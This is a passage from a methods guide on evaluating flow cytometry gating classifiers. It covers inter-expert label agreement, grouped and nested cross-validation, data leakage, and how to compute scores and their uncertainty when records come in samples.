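Na and colleagues note that there is no consensus on how to handle ungated events. Treating "ungated" as a class means the classifier has to learn a category whose members share only the fact that nobody drew a gate around them. They may include debris, unknown cell types, cells changing from one type to another, and ordinary T cells that fell just outside the gate. A classifier that labels one of those T cells as a T cell is marked wrong. Leaving ungated events out is worse, because the classifier can't skip them in a new tube.

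For a program that will count named populations in whole tubes, the middle row is the most useful one to report as the main result. It penalises contamination of the counts without requiring the classifier to reproduce a miscellaneous class. The evaluator has to choose one rule before seeing the scores and apply it to every program in the comparison. Otherwise, the evaluator may be tempted to pick the row that suits a favoured program.

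### How far experts agree

Even when experts use the same list of population names, they draw different gates and can mislabel cells. Suppose two experts are sorting cells into two populations, and each mislabels 10% of them because of fixed habits, such as setting a particular gate too high. If their habits are unrelated, they will agree with each other on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of cells. A perfect classifier will agree with either expert on 90%. A classifier that reproduces the first expert's errors will score 100% on that expert's labels, higher than the perfect classifier, but only 82% on the second expert's.

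Once a classifier's score exceeds the level of agreement between experts, a higher score is no longer evidence of better gating. The classifier can only exceed that level by matching features of the labels that another competent expert would not reproduce.

That point varies a great deal between populations. FlowCAP's organisers ranked the populations in their two re-gated data sets by how well the eight analysts agreed. As they added less consistent populations, average scores fell for both the programs and the individual analysts. They ranked the programs on populations where the analysts' F-measure was above 0.8. One or perhaps two of the eight sets of gates differed noticeably from the rest, but the organisers kept them, arguing that they were valid readings of the data and that dropping them after seeing the results would bias the study.

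In the GateNet study, four experts independently labelled the same hospital samples, and Fisch and colleagues scored each expert against the average of the other three. Agreement was lowest for the gate that divides monocytes by CD14 and CD16, with a median unweighted F1 of 0.707 in blood and 0.684 in cerebrospinal fluid. GateNet averaged 0.824 in blood and 0.886 in cerebrospinal fluid for the same gate. In 15 of the 18 tasks, GateNet's median was closer to the experts' median than the individual experts were.

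Fisch and colleagues take this as a sign that the network gates more reliably than people do, but the comparison favours the network. It trained on labels from all four experts and was tested on labels from the same four, so it could learn the group's shared habits. No expert had that chance, because each was compared with a reference made by three other people. Fisch and colleagues also warn that a higher F1 could mean that the network has fitted the experts' errors.

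Friedrich and colleagues ran a similar comparison in which they named the populations but let participants choose the gating strategy. Seven people submitted nine gatings of five blood samples measured with 27 markers. Seven of the nine submissions kept nearly the same events as valid cells, and two were stricter. Overall agreement with the original study's gates was high.

To find the exceptions, they calculated the effective number of labels for each cell, which is 1 if everyone agrees and rises as the labels diverge. With ten labels for a cell, a 9–1 split gives 1.25, a 7–3 split 1.9 and an even split between two types 2.25. The number reached 2 or more for dendritic cells and for intermediate and non-classical monocytes, which analysts separate by gating on CD14 and CD16. Two independent studies thus found the same weak spot. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that this is because CD14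 falls and CD16 rises gradually from one monocyte subset to the next, with no natural gap between them. A classifier with an F1 of 0.95 on intermediate monocytes has probably learned where one person or group draws the boundary.

### The same hand on both sides

The copying classifier scored 100% because one expert had gated both the training and the test samples. Most laboratories also have one person gate a whole study for consistency.

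*Development of a standardized and validated flow cytometry approach* compares an experienced analyst with a novice on six files. Their counts differed by less than 15% for 20 of 28 populations. When the experienced analyst repeated the work at least two months later, the new counts were within 15% of the old ones for 23 of 28. People seem to be somewhat more consistent with themselves than with others, but two analysts and six files are limited evidence, and the novice's inexperience may explain the difference. In both comparisons, agreement was worst for rare populations and for those defined by a few unevenly expressed markers.

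Shared rules reduce this variation. In *Automated identification of leukocyte subsets improves standardization of database-guided expert-supervised diagnostic orientation*, seven experts from EuroFlow, a consortium that standardises flow cytometry, analysed 26 files by hand and with a tool that classifies events against a database of expert-gated reference samples. Their results varied much less with the tool. It labels every file as if the same expert had analysed it, so the labels are consistent but all of them reflect that expert's habits.

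Whether the habits matter depends on what the classifier is claimed to do. If it only has to gate as the laboratory's own expert would, labels from that expert are the right test. If it is claimed to identify a cell type, someone who did not gate the training samples should gate the test samples without seeing the classifier's output. If that is impractical, a second expert can re-gate ten or so of the test samples. The evaluator can then report how well the classifier agrees with each expert and how well the experts agree with each other.

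A second expert is most useful when several laboratories contribute data. If each laboratory gates its own samples, the score on a held-out laboratory reflects both a new instrument and a new person drawing the gates. Having both experts gate some of the same samples shows how much of the drop in score comes from differences in gating.

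## Build the split and the cross-validation

Once the labels agree across samples and the evaluator knows which units must be new, the rest is mostly bookkeeping. Many mistakes at this stage are mistakes of order, such as picking the best markers first and splitting the data afterwards. The following order avoids most of them:

1. List every identifier that could link two records, such as sample, patient, family, run date, instrument, laboratory and source study.
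2. Delete exact duplicates and mark near-duplicates as linked.
3. Join linked samples into groups.
4. Pick whole groups at random as a locked test set and put them out of reach.
5. Assign the remaining groups to folds.
6. Fit every preprocessing step on the training folds only, then apply it unchanged to the held-out fold.
7. Choose settings in an inner loop, a second cross-validation that uses only the training folds.
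8. Train the final version on everything outside the locked set, and score the locked set once.

### From identifiers to groups

The first five steps are easiest in a table with one row per sample. The evaluator fills in each sample's identifiers, then its group and fold, and each event takes the fold of its sample. Hu's cytomegalovirus tutorial uses the study column this way, with study SDY515 assigned to validation, SDY519 to testing and all other studies to training. Publishing the finished table also shows readers how the data were split. In *REFORMS*, a 32-item reporting checklist for research based on machine learning, Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues (2023) ask authors for the details of their splits.

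Some links between samples are easy to miss. The Human Connectome Project, a brain-imaging study, includes siblings. Sasse and colleagues predicted three psychological scores from its scans, and accuracy was higher overall when siblings could be divided between the training and test sets.

Duplicates can also enter through merged collections. Apicella and colleagues describe "Frankenstein" data sets of COVID-19 chest scans, which people assembled from other collections and redistributed under new names. Two parts of such a data set can contain the same scans. Comparing the files' contents instead of their names will find exact copies. It won't find two exports of one tube with different colour corrections, so those need to be linked by the sample's identifier. *Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)* (Cappi, Chapdelaine and colleagues, 2020), a set of guidelines from engineers at rail, aerospace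 and car companies, recommends keeping altered copies made to enlarge the training data with their originals. It also advises against putting consecutive frames of a video into different sets.

Each sample starts in its own group. Whenever two samples share a patient, or any other unit that the claim treats as new, their groups merge, and this continues until no more merges are possible. Links chain together, so if samples 1 and 2 share a patient, and samples 2 and 3 come from siblings, all three belong to one group.

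Take 12 invented samples from 8 patients, measured in 3 runs. The numbers in the table are sample numbers.

| Patient | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 | |
| B | 2 | | 9 |
| C | | 6 | 10 |
| D | 3, 4 | | |
| E | | 7 | |
| F | | 8 | |
| G | | | 11 |
| H | | | 12 |

If the claim is about new patients measured in runs that also appear in the training data, only samples from the same patient need to stay together. This gives eight groups, four with two samples and four with one.

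### Three ways to make folds

Grouped k-fold cross-validation keeps the folds about equal in size:

1. Sort the groups by number of samples, largest first.
2. Put each group into the fold that has the fewest samples so far.
3. For each fold in turn, train on the other folds and score the one left out.

Leave-one-group-out cross-validation has as many folds as groups:

1. Hold out one group.
2. Train on all the others and score the held-out group.
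3. Repeat until every group has been held out once.

Stratified grouped k-fold also tries to give each fold the same mix of classes:

1. Count the records of each class in each group.
2. Sort the groups from the most uneven class counts to the most even.
3. Put each group into the fold where it leaves the class proportions most alike across folds. If several folds tie, choose the one with the fewest samples.
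4. Train and score as in grouped k-fold.

Suppose the task is to diagnose patients, and A, B, E and F are ill. With four folds, the first and third algorithms give these results:

| Fold | Grouped: patients | Ill / healthy samples | Stratified grouped: patients | Ill / healthy samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, E | 3 / 0 | A, G | 2 / 1 |
| 2 | B, F | 3 / 0 | B, H | 2 / 1 |
| 3 | C, G | 0 / 3 | C, E | 1 / 2 |
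| 4 | D, H | 0 / 3 | D, F | 1 / 2 |

The plain version puts only one class in each fold, which makes the AUC within a fold undefined and leaves each training set unbalanced. The stratified version avoids both problems.

Stratifying matters less for gating, because most samples contain most cell types. *Cross-validation*, a chapter in the manual of the Python library scikit-learn, recommends plain grouped k-fold when the groups have similar class mixes. The stratified method assigns groups to folds one at a time and never moves them, so it can produce unbalanced folds even when a perfectly balanced split exists. Stratifying also makes the folds more alike than new groups of patients would be, so the scores vary too little across folds.

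The library has functions for all three methods, but some of its defaults ignore groups. Its standard function for a single split, `train_test_split`, can't account for groups, so a locked set needs `GroupShuffleSplit` or one of the grouped methods. Setting only the number of folds, such as `cv=5`, also gives cross-validation that ignores groups.

If the evaluator passes in the full table of events, grouped k-fold balances the number of events in each fold, not the number of samples. In the hospital data that Fisch and colleagues used, blood samples contain 120,000 events on average, with an SD of 110,000, so a few large samples could fill a fold. Splitting the table with one row per sample prevents this.

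### Eight, thirty or two hundred samples

The table compares the three methods at different sizes, assuming that every sample comes from a different patient.

| Method | 8 samples | 30 samples | 200 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grouped k-fold | Four folds train on only 6 samples | Usually the best choice; five folds train on 24 | Usually the best choice |
| Leave-one-group-out | Usually the best choice; trains on 7 and needs only 8 rounds | 30 rounds; worthwhile if training is fast and each extra sample still helps | 200 rounds for little gain |
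| Stratified grouped k-fold | Useful for diagnosis if each class has at least as many patients as there are folds | Useful for diagnosis, but 3 ill patients can't fill five folds | Useful if one diagnosis is rare |

The relevant count is the number of groups, not the number of samples. If 200 samples come from four laboratories and the claim is about performance at a new laboratory, there are four groups, and leave-one-group-out cross-validation needs only four rounds.

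As a general rule, scikit-learn recommends five or ten folds over leaving out one record at a time, which often gives a high-variance estimate of the error. But if a classifier still improves quickly with more data, five or ten folds make its error look too high. In GateNet's learning curve for gating, training on 10 or 20 samples often worked about as well as training on all of them. This suggests that five folds would raise the error estimate only slightly with 30 samples, but that with eight, holding out even one more sample could matter.

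Leave-one-group-out also limits the choice of score. With one patient per fold, accuracy can still be calculated for each fold, but AUC can't, because it requires both ill and healthy cases. Sasse and colleagues advise using leave-one-group-out only with scores that can be calculated for each case separately.

A locked test set is worthwhile with 200 samples. Locking 40 leaves 160 for development, so five-fold cross-validation trains each model on 128. With 30 samples, a locked set of six gives only a rough score. With eight samples, locking two leaves only six for development. Smaller data sets do better with nested cross-validation, described below, which tests on every sample.

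If there is a locked test set, someone other than the developer should keep it. Cappi and colleagues recommend keeping the test data secret until the model is fully validated, and letting the test team decide how much it can safely tell the training team. In a small laboratory, a colleague could hold the labels. If the developer changes the classifier after seeing its score on the locked set, the next test needs new samples.

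### When patients cross runs

If the claim is about new patients in new runs, samples that share a run or a patient must go in the same group. Run 1 links samples 1 to 4, patient A links run 1 to run 2, and patient B links run 1 to run 3. All 12 samples then fall into one group, so no split is possible.

This happens whenever units cross instead of nesting, and one returning patient is enough to join two runs. The evaluator has three options.

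The first is to hold out only patients, using the eight groups above. The score then measures performance on new patients but not new runs, because every test sample in the four folds of either method comes from a run that also supplied training samples.

The second option is to hold out one run at a time, which tests performance on new runs but not on new patients. Holding out run 3 leaves patients B and C in both the training and test sets.

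The third is to hold out a run and discard the training samples of any patient who appears in it:

| Held-out run | Test samples | Training samples | Discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 6, 7, 8, 10, 11, 12 | 5, 9 |
| 2 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 2, 3, 4, 9, 11, 12 | 1, 10 |
| 3 | 9, 10, 11, 12 | 1, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 | 2, 6 |

Only this option matches the claim. It removes two of the eight available training samples each time, so the score will somewhat underestimate the performance of a classifier trained on all the data. The evaluator could instead keep all eight training samples and drop the returning patients from the test set, but that leaves only two test samples per run. Both come from patients who came to a single run, and who may be healthier than those who return.

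Testing separately on new patients and on new runs doesn't replace testing on new patients in new runs. Suppose that in the marker model half of the shift's variance comes from the patient and half from the run, and that the classifier corrects perfectly for any patient or run it has seen. It then scores Φ(1/√(0.25 + 0.28125)) = 91.5% both on new patients in familiar runs and on familiar patients in new runs, but only 86.6% on new patients in new runs.

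Complete crossing, where every laboratory measures the same donors, leaves more samples unused. In the experiment by Finak and colleagues, seven laboratories each stained three replicates from each of the same three donors. Holding out a laboratory and removing its donors from training would leave no training data. The evaluator can instead hold out one donor in one laboratory, which gives 3 test samples, and train on the 36 samples from the other two donors in the other six laboratories. The remaining 24 samples go unused. Repeating this for all 21 combinations of donor and laboratory tests every sample once.

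Crossing also occurs when each record describes a pair, such as two proteins that may interact. A random split of the pairs can put both proteins of a test pair into the training data with other partners, which Apicella and colleagues classify as overlap leakage. As with patients and runs, the evaluator can require that one or both proteins in each test pair be absent from the training data.

If the claim is about future runs, the training data should contain only runs that came before the test run.

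### Nested cross-validation

Developers usually choose settings, such as K in the nearest-neighbour method, by cross-validating each candidate and keeping the one with the best average score. That score then overestimates performance on new data, as the best score on a single validation set does.

The best cross-validated score tends to overstate the true performance of the setting that achieved it. Suppose 20 settings all have a true F1 of 0.80, and each cross-validated score has a random error with an SD of 0.01. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 scores will average 0.819. In practice, the errors are partly shared because every setting is scored on the same folds, and an error common to all settings doesn't change their ranking. If three quarters of the error variance is shared, the best score will average 0.809.

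Nested cross-validation removes this bias by choosing the settings again for every test fold:

1. Hold out one outer fold.
2. Divide the remaining groups into inner folds.
3. Cross-validate every candidate setting on the inner folds.
4. Train on all the remaining groups with the winning setting.
5. Score the outer fold once.
6. Repeat for every outer fold and average the scores.

With ten settings, five outer folds and four inner folds, nested cross-validation takes 5 × (10 × 4 + 1) = 205 training runs, compared with 50 for ordinary five-fold cross-validation.

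Different outer folds may lead to different settings, so the score belongs to the whole procedure, including the choice of settings. To get a classifier to use, the developer runs steps 2 to 4 on all the data. Sasse and colleagues point out that ordinary cross-validation also produces a different model in each fold, and that comparing the chosen settings shows how stable the choice is. They also treat the type of classifier, the selection of features and any other decision that depends on the data as settings, so all of these belong in the inner loop. Nesting does not fix the separate mistake of reporting the best fold instead of the average.

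The inner folds must also consist of whole groups. Otherwise the developer may repeat the mistake from the marker model, where tuning on familiar samples favoured no regularisation. Grouped outer folds would still measure accuracy on new samples correctly, but the classifier would be worse than the data allowed.

A locked test set does the same job as the outer loop because its samples play no part in tuning. A team that has one can therefore tune with ordinary grouped cross-validation on the rest of the data. An outer loop is still useful for comparing several types of classifier fairly before opening the locked set.

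### GateNet's five folds

Fisch and colleagues got several of these steps right. They assigned whole samples to folds and trained for 5,000 batches of events or ten passes through the data, whichever came first, so the held-out fold did not affect when training stopped. They also used the same settings in every experiment instead of tuning them for each of the 18 hospital tasks.

The weak point is a supplementary plot of how the unweighted F1 on the Normal Donors data changes with GateNet's settings. Two of these settings control how strongly training favours rare cell types, and a third controls how strongly it favours events that are hard to classify. The plot's scores come from five-fold cross-validation on the same 30 samples that produced the reported 0.796. Fisch and colleagues present the plot as evidence that small changes to such settings make little difference, not as the way they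 chose them. If they fixed the values beforehand, the plot doesn't bias the reported score. If they picked the best point on it, the Normal Donors score is slightly too high, but the hospital scores are unaffected because the choice didn't use hospital data.

The unweighted F1 had an SD of 0.016 across folds, so the five-fold average has an error of about 0.007 if the folds are treated as independent. Picking the best of ten equally good settings would then bias the score upward by about 0.011 on average, and by less if the settings share some of their errors. An unweighted F1 of 0.785 instead of 0.796 would not change the study's conclusions about gating new samples.

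The comparison with other networks is more likely to be biased in GateNet's favor. Fisch and colleagues had explored GateNet's settings on these folds, but they ran DGCyTOF and DeepCyTOF with their original settings, apart from using GateNet's training schedule. Nested cross-validation with the same number of tuning trials for each network would have been fairer.

### Preprocessing and the common errors

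Preprocessing is safe at any time if it applies a fixed formula to each reading separately. For example, Na and colleagues transform each reading x to arcsinh(x/5), which compresses large values and can't carry information between samples. Steps that estimate something from several samples have to be fitted on the training folds alone, separately in each round. These include rescaling by pooled means, reducing many markers to a few combined ones, filling in missing values from similar records and selecting features.

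Normalising before the split is probably the most common error and often one of the mildest. It has no effect in the marker model, because subtracting the same number from every reading moves the data and the threshold together. Decision trees are also unaffected. It can matter for methods that measure distances, such as nearest neighbours, because the scale of each channel determines how much that channel contributes to the distance. Apicella and colleagues accept that the effect may be negligible if the data represent the population well, but warn that small or shifted data sets seldom represent it well. In their simulation, normalising with the test data hid the loss of accuracy caused by a shift between training and test data.

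Selecting features before the split can be far worse. Suppose 20 patients are assigned diagnoses by coin toss, and a laboratory records whether each patient is above or below the median for 1,000 cell populations unrelated to the diagnosis. If the laboratory searches all 20 patients for the population that best separates the two diagnoses, that population will typically classify about 17 of them correctly. A classifier using only that population then scores about 85% in cross-validation, even if each patient's records stay in a single fold, but its true accuracy is 50%. If the laboratory instead repeats the search in each round using only the training folds, the expected score is 50%.

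One study reported 91% accuracy in predicting suicidality in young people from brain scans. Sasse and colleagues recount that the paper was later retracted because the researchers had selected features on the whole data set, and that correcting this error left no predictive power. Apicella and colleagues cite an analysis of 69 studies on classifying attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder, at least 15.9% of which made the same error.

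Oversampling means adding records of a rare class to the data. If a developer copies each rare event until there are ten, then splits the events at random with a fifth held out, a held-out copy will almost certainly have another copy in the training data. Splitting by sample keeps the copies together, but SMOTE creates an artificial record partway between a rare record and one of its nearest neighbours. If the neighbour is in another sample, the new record mixes two samples that the split may later separate. Oversampling before the split also leaves artificial records in the test set and changes its class proportions, and therefore the precision. Oversampling only the training folds avoids these problems. GateNet does this by drawing rare events more often during training.

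Early stopping guards against overfitting by ending a neural network's training when its score on held-out data stops improving. The number of passes through the training data is therefore a setting to tune like any other. If the developer chooses it on the test fold, the reported score is the best of many scores on that fold, which is the bias that nested cross-validation was designed to remove. The developer should instead choose it on whole groups held out from the training folds.

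Those groups must also stay out of the data used to fit the preprocessing. Apicella and colleagues describe a developer who normalises all the training data and then sets part of it aside to decide when to stop training. The final test score is still valid, but training may stop at the wrong point, which can make the classifier worse. They note that common software makes this mistake easy because it sets aside a fraction of the training data regardless of how the developer has already processed it.

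### What a classifier may use from a test sample

A classifier may use any data that will be available in practice. A new tube always arrives with all its events and no labels, so the classifier may use all of a test sample's unlabelled events before it labels the first one.

GateNet's 1,000 context events pass this test, as do the adjustments that DeepCyTOF and CyGate make for each new sample. Na and colleagues explain that CyGate repeats its adjustment if most of the cell types' centres have moved away from those of the training sample. All three programs adapt without expert input, and a laboratory could do the same with every new tube.

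The rule is less obvious for groups of test samples. Sasse and colleagues warn against processing test records together, for example by subtracting the test set's mean. They call this test-to-test leakage because the prediction for one record then depends on the others. The method also fails if a record arrives alone. In gating, the records in a tube arrive together, so a program may subtract the tube's mean. It may also align the 20 tubes of a run if the laboratory will always process a whole run. If the laboratory needs results one tube at a time, the evaluation should feed the program one tube at a time.

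Apicella and colleagues make a similar distinction between inductive and transductive learning. In inductive learning, the classifier is meant for records nobody has seen yet. In transductive learning, the developer only needs to label a fixed, complete set, such as an archive of old samples, and so may use all of that set's unlabelled data, even to select features. A transductive evaluation gives little evidence of performance on next year's samples, unless the developer will repeat the training when they arrive.

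When researchers pool data from several sites, they often correct for differences between the sites. Some correction methods can preserve the differences between ill and healthy people, but to do so they need everyone's diagnosis, including those in the test data. Sasse and colleagues point out that such a correction leaks the labels and can't work on a new patient, whose diagnosis is what the classifier has to predict.

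Gating in stages can have a related problem. Fisch and colleagues divided their hospital data into a sequence of tasks, such as separating white blood cells from the rest, then lymphocytes from other white cells. Each task contains only the events of its parent population. The blood samples average 120,000 events in the first task and 5,300 in the one that divides helper T cells by the marker HLA-DR. The expert gates therefore appear to have determined which events of a test sample the network saw, both as events to classify and as context.

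In a new tube, the network has to apply every earlier gate itself, and its errors accumulate. The cells that the HLA-DR task identifies have passed five gates. If the network keeps 95% of the right cells at each gate and the errors are independent, it keeps about 77% of them after all five. The 18 separate scores are sound tests of single gates, but a laboratory that wants final counts needs a score for the whole sequence. The evaluator can get one by running the sequence on each held-out sample, with no expert gates in between, and scoring only the final populations.

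## Compute the score and its uncertainty when records come in groups

As the first section showed, a classifier's score on the 30 held-out Normal Donors samples would have a margin of error of 0.1 percentage points if all 1.77 million events were independent, and 25 points if only the samples were. The true margin lies between these two values and depends on how much the classifier's accuracy varies from sample to sample.

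### The design effect

Suppose each unit in a test has m records. Let ρ be the intraclass correlation of the outcome, which is 1 when the classifier gets a record right and 0 when it gets it wrong. Grouping multiplies the variance of the measured accuracy by the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Dividing the number of records by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent records that would measure accuracy with the same precision. Survey statisticians devised this correction for interviews with several people from one neighbourhood. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, applies it to classifiers tested on several texts by each author.

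If ρ is 0.05 for the Normal Donors data, which has 59,000 events per sample, the design effect is 1 + 58,999 × 0.05 = 2,951, so the 1.77 million events are equivalent to about 600 independent ones. The standard error is the standard deviation of the score across repeated tests on fresh samples. For an accuracy p measured on n independent records, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). If we treat GateNet's weighted F1 of 0.936 as an accuracy, the standard error is 0.0002 with 1.77 million independent events and 0.010 with 600.

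More events per sample would not help, because when m is large the effective sample size is close to the number of samples divided by ρ, here 30/0.05 = 600. With a tenth as many events per sample, it would still be 598.

Here ρ is the intraclass correlation of the classifier's right and wrong answers, not of the readings. In the marker model, the readings have an intraclass correlation of 0.69, but the fixed threshold's ρ is about 0.14, which is above 0 because its accuracy varies between samples. A classifier that corrected every shift perfectly would be 97.7% accurate in every sample, so its ρ would be 0. The evaluator therefore has to estimate ρ for each classifier and data set.

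The usual method is a one-way analysis of variance, which compares the variation between samples with the variation within them. With thousands of events per sample, it reduces to

ρ ≈ s² / (s² + w),

where s is the SD of the per-sample accuracies and w is the average of p(1 − p) over the samples. Four equally large samples with accuracies of 0.97, 0.95, 0.93 and 0.89 have an s of 0.034 and a w of 0.060, so ρ is about 0.02.

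The standard error of their mean is s/√4 = 0.017, which matches the result from the design effect. An evaluator with large samples can therefore compute the standard error directly from the per-sample scores, without ρ. The formula is still useful for checking whether an assumed ρ is plausible. For example, at an accuracy of 0.936, a ρ of 0.05 means that accuracy varies between samples with an SD of 5.5 points.

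GateNet's results suggest a smaller ρ. Its weighted F1 had an SD of 0.010 over five folds of six samples. If the folds' scores differed only because the folds contained different samples, the scores of single samples would have an SD of about 0.024, which gives a ρ of 0.01 and a standard error of 0.0045. But an SD estimated from five numbers is very uncertain, so these results don't rule out a ρ of 0.05.

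*Beyond Point Estimates* (Hong, Lim and Bae, 2026) shows how grouping can change a conclusion. Using the smartphone activity data from the experiment by Saeb and colleagues, Hong, Lim and Bae trained a small random forest on two people and tested it on 25 others. They then tested whether its unweighted F1 of 0.774 was significantly above a benchmark of 0.755. Treating every record as independent gave a standard error of 0.004 and a p-value below 0.001. Allowing for grouping by person gave a standard error of 0.020 and a p-value of 0.18, so the score was no longer significantly above the benchmark. They chose the benchmark for illustration, but the fivefold difference in standard error comes from the data. It implies a design effect of about 25 and a ρ of roughly 0.07.

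### Resample whole samples

F1 is not a simple proportion, so the formula for the standard error of an accuracy doesn't apply to it directly. The bootstrap works for almost any score. It imitates repeating the study by drawing new data sets from the one at hand:

1. Score each held-out sample and save its table of expert labels against classifier labels.
2. Compute the overall score from these tables.
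3. Draw as many samples as there are in the test, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all. Keep all the events of each sample drawn.
4. Recompute the overall score.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 several thousand times. The middle 95% of the resulting scores is the interval.

The saved tables contain all the counts, so the computer doesn't need to reread the events. *ObGynLongBench* (2026), a benchmark of decisions based on medical records, describes the same procedure for patients with several cases each. *Masked complex non-decimated wavelet features for patient-level classification of contrast-enhanced mammography* (2026) explains that each patient's images have to stay together because resampling them one by one would break the correlation that makes the uncertainty larger.

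To compute the interval, the evaluator should resample the largest unit that the classifier is claimed to generalize to, such as patients when each patient gave several samples. Resampling doesn't correct a bad split. After an event-level split, for example, resampling whole samples gives a reasonable margin of error around a score that is too high.

The bootstrap is unreliable with few groups. Anglin simulated a classifier with a true score of 0.90, tested on between 5 and 50 people with about 30 texts each. The 95% intervals that ignored the grouping contained the true score only about 65% of the time. Resampling whole people raised this rate, but it was still below 90% with fewer than 20 people.

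Anglin got close to 95% by also resampling the texts within each person and adding an invented person with one right and one wrong answer. These changes would do little for cytometry data. An invented sample with two events would have almost no weight among samples of 59,000 events, and resampling events within a sample that size changes its accuracy by only about 0.001.

Anglin's other remedy does apply here. It reduces the effective sample size to account for the small number of units, then uses a Wilson interval, which stays between 0 and 1. For 30 samples and a ρ of 0.05, the 600 effective events fall to about 550, and the 95% interval around 0.936 is 0.912 to 0.954.

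### The spread across folds is not a standard error

Many papers, including that of Fisch and colleagues, report cross-validation results as a mean plus or minus the SD across folds. The SD measures how much scores differ between single folds, and it changes with the number of folds, but readers often mistake it for the margin of error on the mean. If GateNet's 30 samples had been split into 30 folds instead of five, the SD would probably have been about 0.024 instead of 0.010, while the uncertainty of the mean would have changed little.

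Dividing the SD by the square root of the number of folds doesn't give a valid standard error, because the folds aren't independent. In five-fold cross-validation, any two training sets share three quarters of their records, and each fold's test records are training records for the other four.

Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, proved that no formula can fully correct for this. Even with independent records, the variance of the cross-validation average has three parts. For n records in folds of f records each, it is

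σ²/n + (f − 1)ω/n + (n − f)γ/n.

Here σ² is the variance of the error on one record, ω the covariance between errors in the same fold, and γ the covariance between errors in different folds. Only the products of observed errors provide evidence about these quantities, and each product also contains the square of the average error. The three weights in an estimate would have to add up to 0 to cancel that square and to 1 to match the variance, so no estimate can do both for every data set.

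In Bengio and Grandvalet's simulations, ignoring the covariances could produce an error as large as the variance. They point out that repeating the cross-validation with new folds doesn't help, because it reuses the same records. If an evaluator repeated GateNet's five-fold procedure 20 times and divided the SD of 0.010 by the square root of 100, the total number of folds, the standard error would appear to be 0.001, but there would still be only 30 samples.

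Repeated random splitting is a good way to get a steadier score, as long as the evaluator doesn't count the splits as new data. Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, found that 20 random splits could make a score as precise as a single split with up to about 11 times as much test data. Some variance remains however many splits are used, because the data set is finite. Retraining with different random seeds can also give a steadier score, but it doesn't add data either. *Reliability-Centered Evaluation of Sparse Longitudinal CT Lesion-Size Forecasting with Conformal Interval Calibration* (2026) reports such runs only as a measure of training stability, since its test set still consists of 26 patients.

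The usual interval understates the uncertainty by varying amounts. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation: what does it estimate and how well does it do it?*, simulated 90 independent records with 1,000 features. Intervals meant to miss the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time, and would have had to be about 1.6 times as wide to meet the 10% target. They propose a form of cross-validation that estimates the variance better but needs more computation. It is also called "nested", but it is different from the method for choosing settings described in the previous section.

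The best result to report is the score on a locked test set, with an interval computed by resampling the test samples. If the data set is too small for that, cross-validation gives one held-out score per sample. The evaluator can report the mean of these scores with an interval based on their spread, and state that the interval leaves out the effect of shared training data and is probably somewhat too narrow. If the evaluator also reports the SD across folds, it needs to be labeled as such.

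### Compare two classifiers on the same samples

A hard sample tends to be hard for every classifier. The comparison should therefore use the difference between the two scores on each sample, as in this invented example:

| Sample | Classifier 1 | Classifier 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| C | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| D | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.03 |
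| E | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.01 |
| F | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.03 |
| Mean | 0.913 | 0.893 | 0.020 |

The 95% interval for the mean difference between the two classifiers' scores is 0.011 to 0.029. It is narrow because sample D's difficulty lowers both scores, and this effect cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. Separate 95% intervals, calculated from each classifier's six scores, run from 0.86 to 0.96 and from 0.84 to 0.95, and overlap too much to show the difference.

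With the bootstrap, the evaluator draws one set of samples in each round and scores both classifiers on it. If the evaluator uses the design effect instead, ρ has to describe the differences between the two classifiers, not either classifier's own answers. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) estimates ρ this way for language models, with exam subjects as the units.

The result applies to the two trained classifiers in the table. To claim that one method is better than another, the evaluator also has to train both several times on different sets of samples.

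### Pool the events or average the samples

There are two ways to get one number from many samples. A pooled score puts all the events together and counts each event once. An averaged score computes a score for each sample and counts each sample once. They can differ widely if samples vary in size:

| Sample | Events | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90,000 | 88,200 | 0.98 |
| B | 5,000 | 4,000 | 0.80 |
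| C | 5,000 | 3,500 | 0.70 |
| Pooled | 100,000 | 95,700 | 0.957 |
| Average of samples | | | 0.827 |

The pooled score is nearly the same as sample A's score. It is the right score for a laboratory that wants to know what share of all its events will get the correct label. A clinic that reports one result per patient needs the averaged score, because patients B and C matter as much as patient A.

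When samples differ in size, a pooled score is also less certain than you would expect from the number of samples. If the samples are large, a pooled score from k samples of unequal size is about as certain as one from k/(1 + c²) samples of equal size, where c is the SD of the sample sizes divided by their mean. For the hospital blood samples, c is about 0.92, so the 64 samples are equivalent to about 35 of equal size. In the Normal Donors data, where sizes vary much less, the correction is negligible.

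### Populations with a handful of cells

Averaging F1 over samples works badly for rare populations, because one cell whose label is disputed can change a sample's score by 0.2. In the hospital blood samples, plasma cells make up 0.023% of the roughly 12,000 lymphocytes in a sample, or about three cells. A classifier that finds all three and nothing else has an F1 of 1. If it misses one, F1 falls to 0.8, and if it misses two, to 0.5.

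If a sample has no plasma cells and the classifier reports none, F1 is 0/0, which is undefined. Programs may drop such samples, count them as 0 or count them as 1. Suppose a classifier has an F1 of 0.90 in each of six samples that contain plasma cells, and correctly reports none in four that don't. Its average F1 is 0.90 if the four samples are dropped, 0.54 if they count as 0 and 0.94 if they count as 1. Papers often leave out which convention they used.

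For rare populations, it is better to add up the true positives, false positives and missed cells over all the samples and compute one F1 from the totals. The evaluator can still get an interval by resampling whole samples, and should report the number of samples as well as the number of cells, because one patient can supply most of the cells. The share of plasma cells in the hospital samples has an SD of 0.052%, more than twice its mean, so a few samples probably supply most of the plasma cells.

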